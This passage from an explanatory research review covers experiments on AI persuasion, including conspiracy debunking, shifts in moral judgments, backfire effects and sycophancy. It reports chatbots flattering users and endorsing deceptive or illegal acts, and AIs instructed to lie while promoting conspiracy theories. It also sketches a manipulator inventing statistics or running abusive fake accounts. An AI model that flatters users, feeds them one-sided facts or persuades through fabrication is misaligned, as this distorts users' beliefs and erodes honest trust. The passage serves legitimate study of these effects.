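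The link between claims and persuasion is partly correlational. Researchers randomly assigned instructions, so they can be confident that telling a model to use facts increased persuasion. But that instruction also changes the model's tone, its choice of arguments and how often it asks questions, and any of these could have caused the increase. The estimated correlation of 0.77 is also very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight sets of instructions to compare.

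Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly by making some AI persuaders write about as much as the debaters did, around 50 words per message instead of 294, and wait about a minute and a half before replying. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which removed the AI's entire lead over the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

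This shows that AI's advantage depends on writing a lot, quickly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits also left less room to explain each claim, slowed the conversation and made the AI seem more human. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, not 4.2. Perhaps each further claim adds less than the one before, as the congestion charge example suggests.

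The limited AI made more than twice as many claims per conversation as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. Either the debaters chose better claims or they did something else that persuaded people just as well. Researchers could test how much the number of claims matters by having an AI send messages of the same length at the same speed, with either three claims explained in detail or twelve stated briefly. If they first divided participants into strong opponents, mild opponents and people near the middle, the experiment would also show whether a long list of facts works on those who disagree most.

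## Can AI change views tied to morality, identity or worldview?

Older research on value-relevant involvement suggests that an AI that moves indifferent people by 10 points on a 100-point scale would move people whose values are at stake by only about 4. In studies of AI persuasion on conspiracy theories, moral dilemmas and transgender rights, people's views have often moved by more than 4 points. It is less clear whether these views were the deep commitments the older research describes.

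### Conspiracy theories

One common explanation is that people keep believing conspiracy theories despite evidence because the beliefs meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested a simpler explanation, that believers had never seen evidence good or specific enough to answer their own reasons. Someone who thinks the US government staged the 9/11 attacks may know a lot about how steel behaves in a fire, and a general fact-check won't address that.

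In the experiments, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their version of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. With a 20% fall, someone who started at 80 out of 100 would drop to 64 and still lean towards the theory. But 16 points is about as far as initial opponents moved in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on policy issues.

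Belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, so commitment didn't prevent persuasion, though it could have reduced it. If belief fell by 25 points among casual believers and by 10 among committed ones, AI would have persuaded both groups and the prediction about values would still be right. To settle this, researchers need to compare people who start out equally confident in the theory but differ in whether they call it important to their worldview.

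Some conspiracy theories may not involve values. A person can be 90% sure that the CIA killed President Kennedy and change her mind without giving up any of her values. Two later trials used conspiracy theories more closely tied to identity.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. An AI fact-checked the claim each participant described. This reduced their confidence in the claim more than either a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest election deniers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. However, their confidence also had the most room to fall, and some of the change may be regression to the mean.

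The other trial, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In the initial sample, 556 people (23%) endorsed three or more of these theories. The more of them people endorsed, the less favourably they felt towards Jews, with a correlation of −0.24. The link was weaker for other conspiracy theories, which suggests that prejudice helps to sustain the antisemitic ones. Talking to a chatbot that disputed the theories with facts durably reduced belief in them, and ADL reports that it also made participants more favourable towards Jews.

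The effect persists when many details of the conversation change. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,290 people in which researchers removed features of the dialogue one at a time. According to an earlier version of the paper, the effect persisted in most of the variations. It also doesn't depend on people trusting machines more than humans. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a trial with 955 people, the model worked about equally well when researchers presented it as a human expert.

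The drop in belief probably varied widely around the average. In the standard dialogue in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation of belief ratings rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it. If everyone's rating had fallen by the same amount, the standard deviation would not have changed. Part of the increase arose because only people whose initial ratings were in the upper half of the scale could take part, while their later ratings could be anywhere on it. But some participants probably gave up most of their belief while others kept nearly all of it, and the second group may be the people whose values were at stake.

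Other ways of countering conspiracy theories tend to have modest effects. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, who combined 56 samples and found a small positive effect on average. The studies used many measures and methods, so the average is only a rough benchmark for AI.

### AI can also spread conspiracy theories

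In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. It substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered belief when it argued against it, and arguing against it was not consistently more effective. The group that heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than the other group did, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

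Debunking did better than promotion in other respects. It produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the effect of promotion. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. When researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

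Because the participants were unsure from the start, many probably had a wide latitude of noncommitment. The experiments show that AI can sway undecided people towards or away from a theory, but not that it could convince a firm sceptic, or that the people it convinced would come to see the theory as part of who they are.

### Moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change judgments of right and wrong, rather than beliefs about what happened, such as conspiracy theories. The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

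After rating an act, participants spent five minutes talking to a chatbot. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgment, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it discussed something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
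|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On a 100-point scale, the immediate changes would be about 16 points towards strictness and 6 towards leniency. The further movement over the next two weeks was not statistically significant. Judgments about how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently.

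The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move their ratings the same way. The neutral row wouldn't show this effect because it averages high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a cleaner test.

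The choice of acts is a bigger limitation. Teng and colleagues picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that judgments could move either way. Average confidence in those ratings was only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Social judgment theory predicts that people will change their minds about things they are unsure of, so the results don't contradict the theory.

Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues also infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since one of the chatbots talked about pets.

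*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the more general question of whether AI can change how people reason about moral dilemmas. The study used two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do) and one that argued from utilitarianism (the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall). In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions, in about 49 exchanges each, and made a judgment after each discussion.

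Someone who approves of harming one person to save five may care a lot about the five, or may just not mind harming people. To separate these motives, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does a lot of good, so the two moral theories disagree about it. In the other ten, a similar act does less good, and both theories reject it. Let *c* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *i* the share she rejects when they disagree. Then:

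- utilitarian inclination: *U* = *c* − *i*
- deontological inclination: *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

Someone might reject nine of the ten acts on which the theories agree and five of the ten on which they disagree. Her scores would be *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. If a conversation leads her to reject only three of the acts on which the theories disagree, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls slightly, to 0.75.

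The table gives the average scores in standardised units:

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deontological AI** | | | |
| Deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| **Utilitarian AI** | | | |
| Deontological inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each AI strengthened the inclination it argued for by about one standard deviation (SD) and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. These effects are large for views that would be expected to resist persuasion. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Relative to that group, the two AIs strengthened the inclinations they argued for by 0.77 and 0.67 SD.

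### Is a judgment about one case a moral value?

A moral value is a standard that a person applies to many cases, such as the principle that jobs should go to the best candidate. A person's rating of how wrong it is for a manager to promote his relative depends on this standard, but also on how the person imagines the situation. If a chatbot suggests that the relative performed poorly because of illness, the rating might fall from 8 to 6 without any change in the person's view of nepotism. If the person's values had changed, they should also become more lenient towards a headteacher who hires his nephew.

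Participants in both studies judged only the moral cases they had discussed, so the results two weeks later may partly reflect conclusions they remembered.

Lyu and colleagues came closest to a proper test, because participants in their second experiment also rated 11 policies that the AI had not been instructed to discuss. The researchers estimated how much each AI's influence on people's moral inclinations changed their support for each policy. By shifting moral inclinations, the deontological AI lowered agreement with abortion freedom by an estimated 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, and with the other policies by 0.20 to 0.44 points. The utilitarian AI had no detectable effect on policy support through moral inclinations.

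These estimates assume that people's deontological inclination caused their opposition to the policies. But the experiment randomised only the AI, and people with a strong inclination may oppose the policies for other reasons. Oddly, support fell both for banning private gun ownership and for torturing terrorists, so people didn't simply move to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to approve any new policy that might do wrong. Participants had also just considered 20 harmful acts with an AI that argued against committing them, so they may simply have kept saying no when asked about the policies.

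### Support for transgender rights

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion on transgender rights, an issue on which many people do have moral convictions. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights, or to no conversation. Participants had already completed a questionnaire measuring how much weight they gave to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to appeal to the concerns that mattered most to each person. With someone who valued authority, for example, it might cite the positions of medical organisations.

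The table shows the effects after adjusting for participants' initial views and for people who dropped out:

| | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Agreement with statements supporting transgender rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |

After a week, none of the effects was clearly different from zero. The effects on warmth and willingness to act seem to have faded. The effect on agreement with the statements didn't shrink, but the estimate became less certain because only 1,155 people remained in the study.

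The immediate change in warmth is close to the 4 points predicted from the older research on values. This may be a coincidence, because that prediction was about opinions of a policy, and nobody tested the same chatbot on an issue with less moral content. GPT-4o was also instructed to be brief and avoid arguing, whereas the most persuasive models in other experiments gave many facts.

Dropout weakens even the immediate results. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before finishing the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people who disliked the message were more likely to leave, those who remained would look more supportive even if the AI had persuaded nobody. Under the worst assumptions about who left, the effect on warmth could be as low as −2 points, and only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero.

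People who scored high on purity, loyalty or authority increased their agreement with the statements less than others did. This fits the idea that values make people harder to persuade, but the finding was exploratory and didn't hold for every outcome.

### Does it help to match the argument to the person's values?

GPT-4o didn't match its arguments to participants very closely. It relied most heavily on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about. It used both of the participant's top two concerns in 36% of conversations, only one in 48% and neither in 16%.

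Crabtree and colleagues found that full matching was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth than no matching straight after the conversation, but they found no clear difference a week later. They didn't randomise matching, so this doesn't show that matching caused the extra warmth. Because the AI nearly always talked about fairness, the best-matched participants tended to be those who already valued it. The researchers controlled for this and for ideology, but receptive people may also have given replies that made it easier for the AI to appeal to their values.

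Experiments that did randomise the type of argument offer less support for matching arguments to people's values. The Republicans in the election-fraud trial responded about equally to an AI that tailored its arguments to their values and to one that tailored only its information. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages from a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Appeals to moral values also did poorly in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. GPT-4o matched its arguments to people's values only loosely even when told to, so better matching might still help, but there is little evidence so far that it does.

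### Attacking the reason behind an attitude

Fact-checks often correct a belief while leaving the related attitude almost unchanged. Velez, Liu and Clifford (2025), in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, suggest that this happens because many fact-checks target beliefs that the attitude doesn't depend on. They used a language model to ask people about a deeply held political attitude and the belief most central to it, which they call the focal belief. Participants then read a factual argument against their focal belief, an argument against a distal belief (one relevant to the attitude that they hadn't mentioned), or a placebo.

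Suppose a man strongly opposes a refugee centre in his town. When the AI asks why, he says that crime rises wherever such centres open. This is his focal belief. He also thinks the centre will cost the town money but doesn't mention it, so this is a distal belief. He is 80% sure of both. Each percentage point of confidence in the crime claim lowers his support for the centre by 0.5 points, while each percentage point of confidence in the cost claim lowers it by only 0.1. Good evidence against either claim reduces his confidence in it from 80% to 60%. The effect on his attitude is then:

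- if the AI rebuts the crime claim, 20 × 0.5 = 10 points more support
- if it rebuts the cost claim, 20 × 0.1 = 2 points more support

A fact-checker would consider both corrections equally successful, but one changes the person's attitude five times as much. Velez, Liu and Clifford found the same pattern in two large online samples. Arguments weakened both focal and non-focal beliefs, and the effects lasted at least a week. But arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and those changes lasted longer.

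People don't always know why they hold an attitude, and some of the reasons they give are rationalisations. But if all of them were, rebutting a focal belief would have no special effect on the attitude. This effect could also occur because people pay more attention to an argument that answers what they have just said, even if it isn't their real reason.

This may help explain why the conspiracy dialogues worked, because the AI replied to each believer's specific version of the theory. It also suggests that statistics can't rebut an objection based on values. For example, a resident might oppose a car-free centre because she thinks a city shouldn't tell people how to travel. An AI could still offer her a moral argument, but the experiments on focal beliefs don't show how well that would work.

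A manipulator can easily find a person's focal belief by having a chatbot ask about it. The chatbot could then invent a crime statistic as easily as cite a real one.

### Party loyalty and religious commitment

Among views tied to values, AI has most clearly changed conspiracy beliefs, which involve factual claims, and judgments about moral cases on which many people may have had no settled view. The effects on views about transgender rights, where convictions are stronger, were smaller and mostly faded or became uncertain within a week. Researchers have done much less to test whether AI can change party loyalty or religious commitment.

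The election-fraud trial involved a belief associated with one party, but a Republican can stop believing that ballots were stolen and still identify just as strongly with the party. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, conversations about the presidential candidates barely changed how people felt about the parties. Those conversations weren't designed to weaken party loyalty, so a direct test would have an AI argue against someone's party and measure whether they still identify with it.

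Party loyalty affects how people respond to an AI. In *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers warned some participants that the model was biased against their party. These participants argued back more, and the AI was 23–28% less successful at correcting their beliefs, though about three quarters of the effect remained.

None of these trials tested whether an AI could change someone's religious commitment. An AI might weaken a belief that depends on a checkable claim, such as the age of a relic, but many people's faith rests more on personal experience, trust or belonging to a community. Trying to talk people out of their religion for an experiment would raise ethical problems. In a milder test, researchers could ask church members whether their church should ordain women and have the AI argue from the church's own scriptures.

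The AI trials also provide little evidence about people who have publicly committed to a view. They mostly recruited individuals online, who could change an answer without anyone they knew finding out. A parish priest or the chair of a local party would have much more to lose by changing their mind. The Sherifs and their colleagues, by contrast, studied people such as Indian nationalists and temperance supporters, whose friends and allies knew where they stood.

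## Can talking to an AI make existing views stronger?

A conversation that fails to change someone's mind may still strengthen their existing view. An AI that argues against the view might provoke them into defending it, and an AI that agrees might give them new reasons to hold it. Researchers have looked for the first effect, called backfire, since the 1970s and have rarely found it. Most experiments on agreeable chatbots date from 2025 and 2026.

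### The search for backfire

In a classic 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, students read two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. They judged the study that supported their own view to be better designed, and reported afterwards that their view had grown stronger. If mixed evidence strengthens the views of both sides, they move further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarisation. But the experiment relied on students' own reports of how their opinions had changed, a weakness that Velez and Liu (2024) note in *Confronting Core Issues*. Later researchers who measured attitudes directly failed to reproduce the result.

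In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false claim could strengthen people's belief in it. One correction, about the supposed discovery of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, backfired only among conservatives who rated Iraq as the country's most important issue. That fits the idea that people reject more messages about issues they care about, but the researchers picked out this group after seeing the data, so the finding needed to be tested with new data.

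New tests mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tried corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and didn't find it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) found no backfire in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, even though they ran one of them days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested repulsion directly in the laboratory experiments mentioned earlier. Neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike of the other person made participants move their opinions further from that person's.

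Defenders of the backfire effect reasonably replied that an issue can dominate the news without mattering much to a particular participant, and that attacking a view may strengthen it only when the person cares deeply about it. Researchers couldn't easily test this while every participant had to read the same text.

### Five experiments on the issues people care about most

Velez and Liu used a language model to get around the problem. They asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, turned each answer into a statement that the participant could rate, and wrote arguments for and against it. The last three experiments used GPT-3.5, an improved version. Participants read the arguments but didn't talk with the model.

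| Experiment | People | What they read | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Four short arguments for their view, four against, or two of each | No clear change in agreement; certainty slightly lower in one comparison |
| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after giving their first ratings | No clear change in agreement; certainty slightly lower |
| 3 | About 2,000 recruited | A civil but passionate paragraph against their view, or an unrelated text | Agreement 0.51 points lower on a 7-point scale; certainty unchanged |
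| 4 | 2,017 recruited | A hostile paragraph against their view, or an unrelated text | Willingness to defend the view +0.19; willingness to bear costs for it +0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: defence −0.22, costs +0.09 (unclear). Hostile: defence −0.02 (unclear), costs +0.20 |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers tried to make hardening as likely as possible by telling half of the participants not to worry about whether each argument was accurate and to consider what it meant to them, given their existing beliefs. Participants did resist, dismissing or disparaging about 9% of the arguments for their own view and 25% of those against it in Experiment 1. Yet their agreement with their own position differed between groups by no more than 0.03 points on the 7-point scale, so people can evidently reject an argument without becoming more extreme.

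The arguments weren't unusually feeble either. When other people compared GPT-3's opposing arguments with ones written by humans, they found them about equally persuasive.

Certainty fell wherever it changed in these two experiments. The largest drop in Experiment 1 was 0.88 points out of 100, or 0.12 SD, among people who read a mixture of arguments. In Experiment 2, opposing or mixed arguments lowered certainty by up to 0.18 points on a 9-point scale, about 0.09 SD. Participants also read arguments about an issue on which they had no strong opinion, and their certainty about it fell by up to about 0.26 SD. Strong attitudes therefore changed less than weak ones, but in the same direction.

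Everyone in the first two experiments read some arguments, and the researchers compared people who read opposing or mixed arguments with people who read only supportive ones. This comparison would have shown no difference if every kind of argument had strengthened people's views equally. The ratings from before and after Experiment 2 make that unlikely, since certainty fell among people who saw opposing arguments and didn't rise among those who saw only supportive ones.

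The more serious problem is a ceiling effect in Experiment 1. Participants' average certainty before reading an argument was 97 out of 100, and 71% chose 100, so the experiment could detect decreases in certainty far more easily than increases.

Before Experiment 4, Velez and Liu therefore tested new measures on 338 people and adopted two. The first measures whether participants would defend their position in demanding settings, such as a public interview or a campus speech. The second measures what they would sacrifice for it. Velez and Liu call the second measure "attitude extremity", but it concerns commitment, not the position's distance from neutral. Only 13% of participants reached the top of the defence scale, and fewer than 1% reached the top of the sacrifice scale.

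They also made the messages much more hostile. For instance, a participant who supported free public universities read a tirade that told people to "stop expecting handouts". These messages made participants more willing to defend their views and to make sacrifices for them. The effect on willingness to make sacrifices equals 56% of the gap between people with low and high political knowledge.

### Does hostility cause the hardening?

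Experiment 5 compared hostile and civil messages directly, with mixed results. The hostile message again made people more willing to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but unlike in Experiment 4, it didn't make them more willing to defend their position. The civil message made people less willing to defend their position but had no clear effect on their willingness to bear costs.

Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that a hostile attack can increase commitment, but weaker evidence that it does so more than a polite one. On the costs scale, the effect was 0.20 points for the hostile message and 0.09 for the civil one, each with a margin of error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that tone matters is better on the defence scale, where the civil message lowered willingness by 0.22 points and the hostile one left it almost unchanged.

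People who have just read an insult may also want to fight back for reasons that have little to do with the issue. Velez and Liu similarly suggest that people may respond to aggression with aggression. Participants answered right after reading the message, so it is unknown whether the extra commitment outlasts the anger.

### What this does to social judgment theory

Under the simple rule based on social judgment theory, whether a message attracts or repels people depends only on how far it is from their own view. Participants in Experiment 3 read a rebuttal of their position on the issue they had named as important, which is about as far from their view as a message can get. According to the rule, they should have moved away from the rebuttal, but they moved towards it by 0.51 points, or about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale.

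Some participants may have held weaker views than the design intended. The effect of 0.26 SD implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 0.8 in Experiment 2, so either many people in this sample agreed only mildly with their "core" position or some answered carelessly. But people who knew more about politics moved 0.43 points further than people who knew less. Carelessness doesn't explain that well, and neither does the idea that informed people are the quickest to explain away what they dislike.

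A defender of the theory could say that hostility makes a message seem further from the reader's own view, so that it falls in the latitude of rejection when a polite version wouldn't. Velez and Liu didn't measure latitudes, so their data can't rule this out. But this would substantially revise the theory, because a message's position would no longer be enough to predict whether it backfires.

An experiment could separate the effect of tone from the effect of distance, meaning how far the argument is from the reader's own view, by varying both. People who oppose all restrictions on cars would read a polite or abusive case for either closing one street or banning cars altogether. If distance matters, the polite case for a ban should backfire more than the polite case for closing one street. If tone matters, the abusive case for closing one street should backfire too.

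These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, which are usually polite, because Velez and Liu had to instruct the model to attack people. But a manipulator could give the same instruction. A campaign that wanted its own supporters to donate or canvass might run abusive accounts that pose as the other side. The campaign would benefit without anyone changing sides.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

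Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophantic AI affects political attitudes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it. Each then talked to a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, challenged it, discussed gun control without special instructions,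 or chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports these effects:

- The validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points.
- The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.
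- GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

The second result is further evidence against backfire, this time on issues that provoke strong feelings. Participants' attitudes became more moderate on average after they talked to the challenging chatbot, even though they thought it was highly biased. They thought the validating chatbot was unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what it told them.

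An increase of 2.68 points is small compared with the typical effect of AI persuaders, which move people 9 points towards a new position. This may be partly because people who already hold a firm view have little room to become more extreme. Certainty rose more than extremity did.

Views about one's own behaviour may be easier to reinforce. In an experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that the sycophantic AI left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, compared with the other AI. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the flattery, because the non-sycophantic AI may have made people less sure of themselves than they would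 have been without any conversation, for example if it pointed out the other person's side.

### One-sided facts or flattery?

A sycophantic chatbot both praises the user's opinion and supplies facts that favour it. Rathje and colleagues tested these separately in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three developers. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic one produced more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. When they only validated or disagreed, there was no difference in how extreme attitudes became, though validation made conversations more enjoyable. The selected facts therefore seem to change attitudes, while the praise may encourage people to use the chatbot again.

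This comparison is between agreement and disagreement, so some of the gap comes from the moderating effect of opposing facts. However, a trial described in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Few participants were likely to have firm views about it. Biased search results had a strong effect on attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew something about the system.

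One-sided facts can reinforce a view even if every fact is true and the user reasons carefully. Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that rent control helps tenants in the long run. Each fact in its favour is 1.5 times as likely to come up if she is right as if she is wrong. A chatbot notices which way she leans and gives her four such facts. If she takes them for a fair sample, her confidence changes like this:

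- Her odds at the start are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
- After four facts, they are 1.5 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 7.6.
- Odds of 7.6 correspond to a confidence of about 88%.

A neighbour who starts at 40% and receives four facts on the other side ends at about 12%. The gap between the two has grown from 20 points to 76, though nobody has lied to either of them. The tenant wrongly treats the facts as a fair sample. A chatbot that always looks for supportive facts would probably have found four whether or not she was right, so the facts should hardly have changed her mind.

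Batista and Griffiths (2026) make this argument formally in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They tested it with 557 people, who had to discover a hidden rule from examples. Seeing examples chosen to fit their current guess made people more confident without helping them find the rule. An ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

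### Do ordinary chatbots push people further the way they lean?

The largest experiment on this question, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found the opposite. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

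The chatbot was sycophantic, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. But talking to it reduced the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was about 1.03 SD without a chatbot and 0.22 SD smaller with one, a reduction of roughly a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

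A more sycophantic version raised the share of supportive considerations to 77%, which removed most of the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. So sycophancy does work in the direction people fear, but in the ordinary chatbot, the 38% of considerations on the other side more than offset this effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Two of their results fit this explanation. Convergence was weaker when the chatbot was more sycophantic than people were used to, and among people who rarely use AI.

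Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision. This increase resembles the overconfidence that Rathje and colleagues found, but many of the decisions had moved away from the person's initial leaning, so it doesn't show that existing views grew stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann asked separately how sure people were that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured, and found no sign that people on opposite sides grew further apart on this measure. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 SD, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

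An ordinary chatbot inflated people's confidence in the rule-finding task but brought people's views closer together in the decision experiment. This may be because the chatbot in the decision experiment mentioned arguments on both sides, whereas examples that merely fit someone's guess about a rule give them no reason to doubt it.

These results probably apply to current chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones as of September 2026. All of them raised more considerations for the user's side than against it. On average, they were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and there has been no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

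It is less clear whether the results apply to convictions. Someone who heard about a lottery two minutes ago may lean towards taking the safe payment but has no long-held view to entrench. The gun-control result for GPT-4o without special instructions is more relevant, and it also shows no significant increase in extremity. With a conspiracy believer or a committed partisan, a chatbot might raise fewer opposing points, or the user might ignore them.

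*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing convictions. It asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and state their view. A chatbot then agreed or disagreed with that view, while speaking as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one. No combination made attitudes more or less extreme than the others did.

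This is weaker evidence against reinforcement than it sounds. Every group had a conversation about the issue, so all four versions could have strengthened attitudes equally. Participants also rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own opinion, so most presumably started near the top of the scale, as Velez and Liu's participants had.

Agreement did change how people felt about their opponents, depending on who seemed to be agreeing. Participants who heard a chatbot agree with them in the voice of the other party became 4.3 points warmer towards that party, on a 100-point scale, than people who heard agreement from their own side.

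### What happens when people argue their own side?

In classroom debates, students who argue against their own position tend to become less polarised, which suggests that playing devil's advocate is less likely to reinforce people's views than making the case for what they already believe. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected the same with a chatbot but found the reverse.

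The 527 American participants argued either for or against their own view on a contested issue, such as whether everyone should be able to vote by post. Most argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, while 58 wrote an essay on their own. Immediately afterwards, people who had argued for their own view with the chatbot had moved 0.20 SD further towards the opposing view than people who had argued against their own view. The gap between how favourably they saw people on their own side and people on the other side had also narrowed by 0.21 SD more than it had for people who had argued against their own view.

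This happened because the chatbot always argued against whatever position the participant took. People who defended their own view heard the case against it, while those who played devil's advocate heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. The experiment is therefore consistent with both parts of the earlier evidence, since opposing arguments moderated people's views and supportive ones may have cancelled some of the benefit of thinking through the other side.

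The essays help to check this. Among people who argued their own side, those who talked to a chatbot moved 0.43 SD further towards the opposing view than those who wrote an essay alone. Among the devil's advocates, who argued against their own view, those who talked to a chatbot moved no further than those who wrote alone. Both comparisons are imprecise because few people wrote essays. About 17% of the devil's advocates failed to argue against the chatbot, which probably weakened the results for that group.

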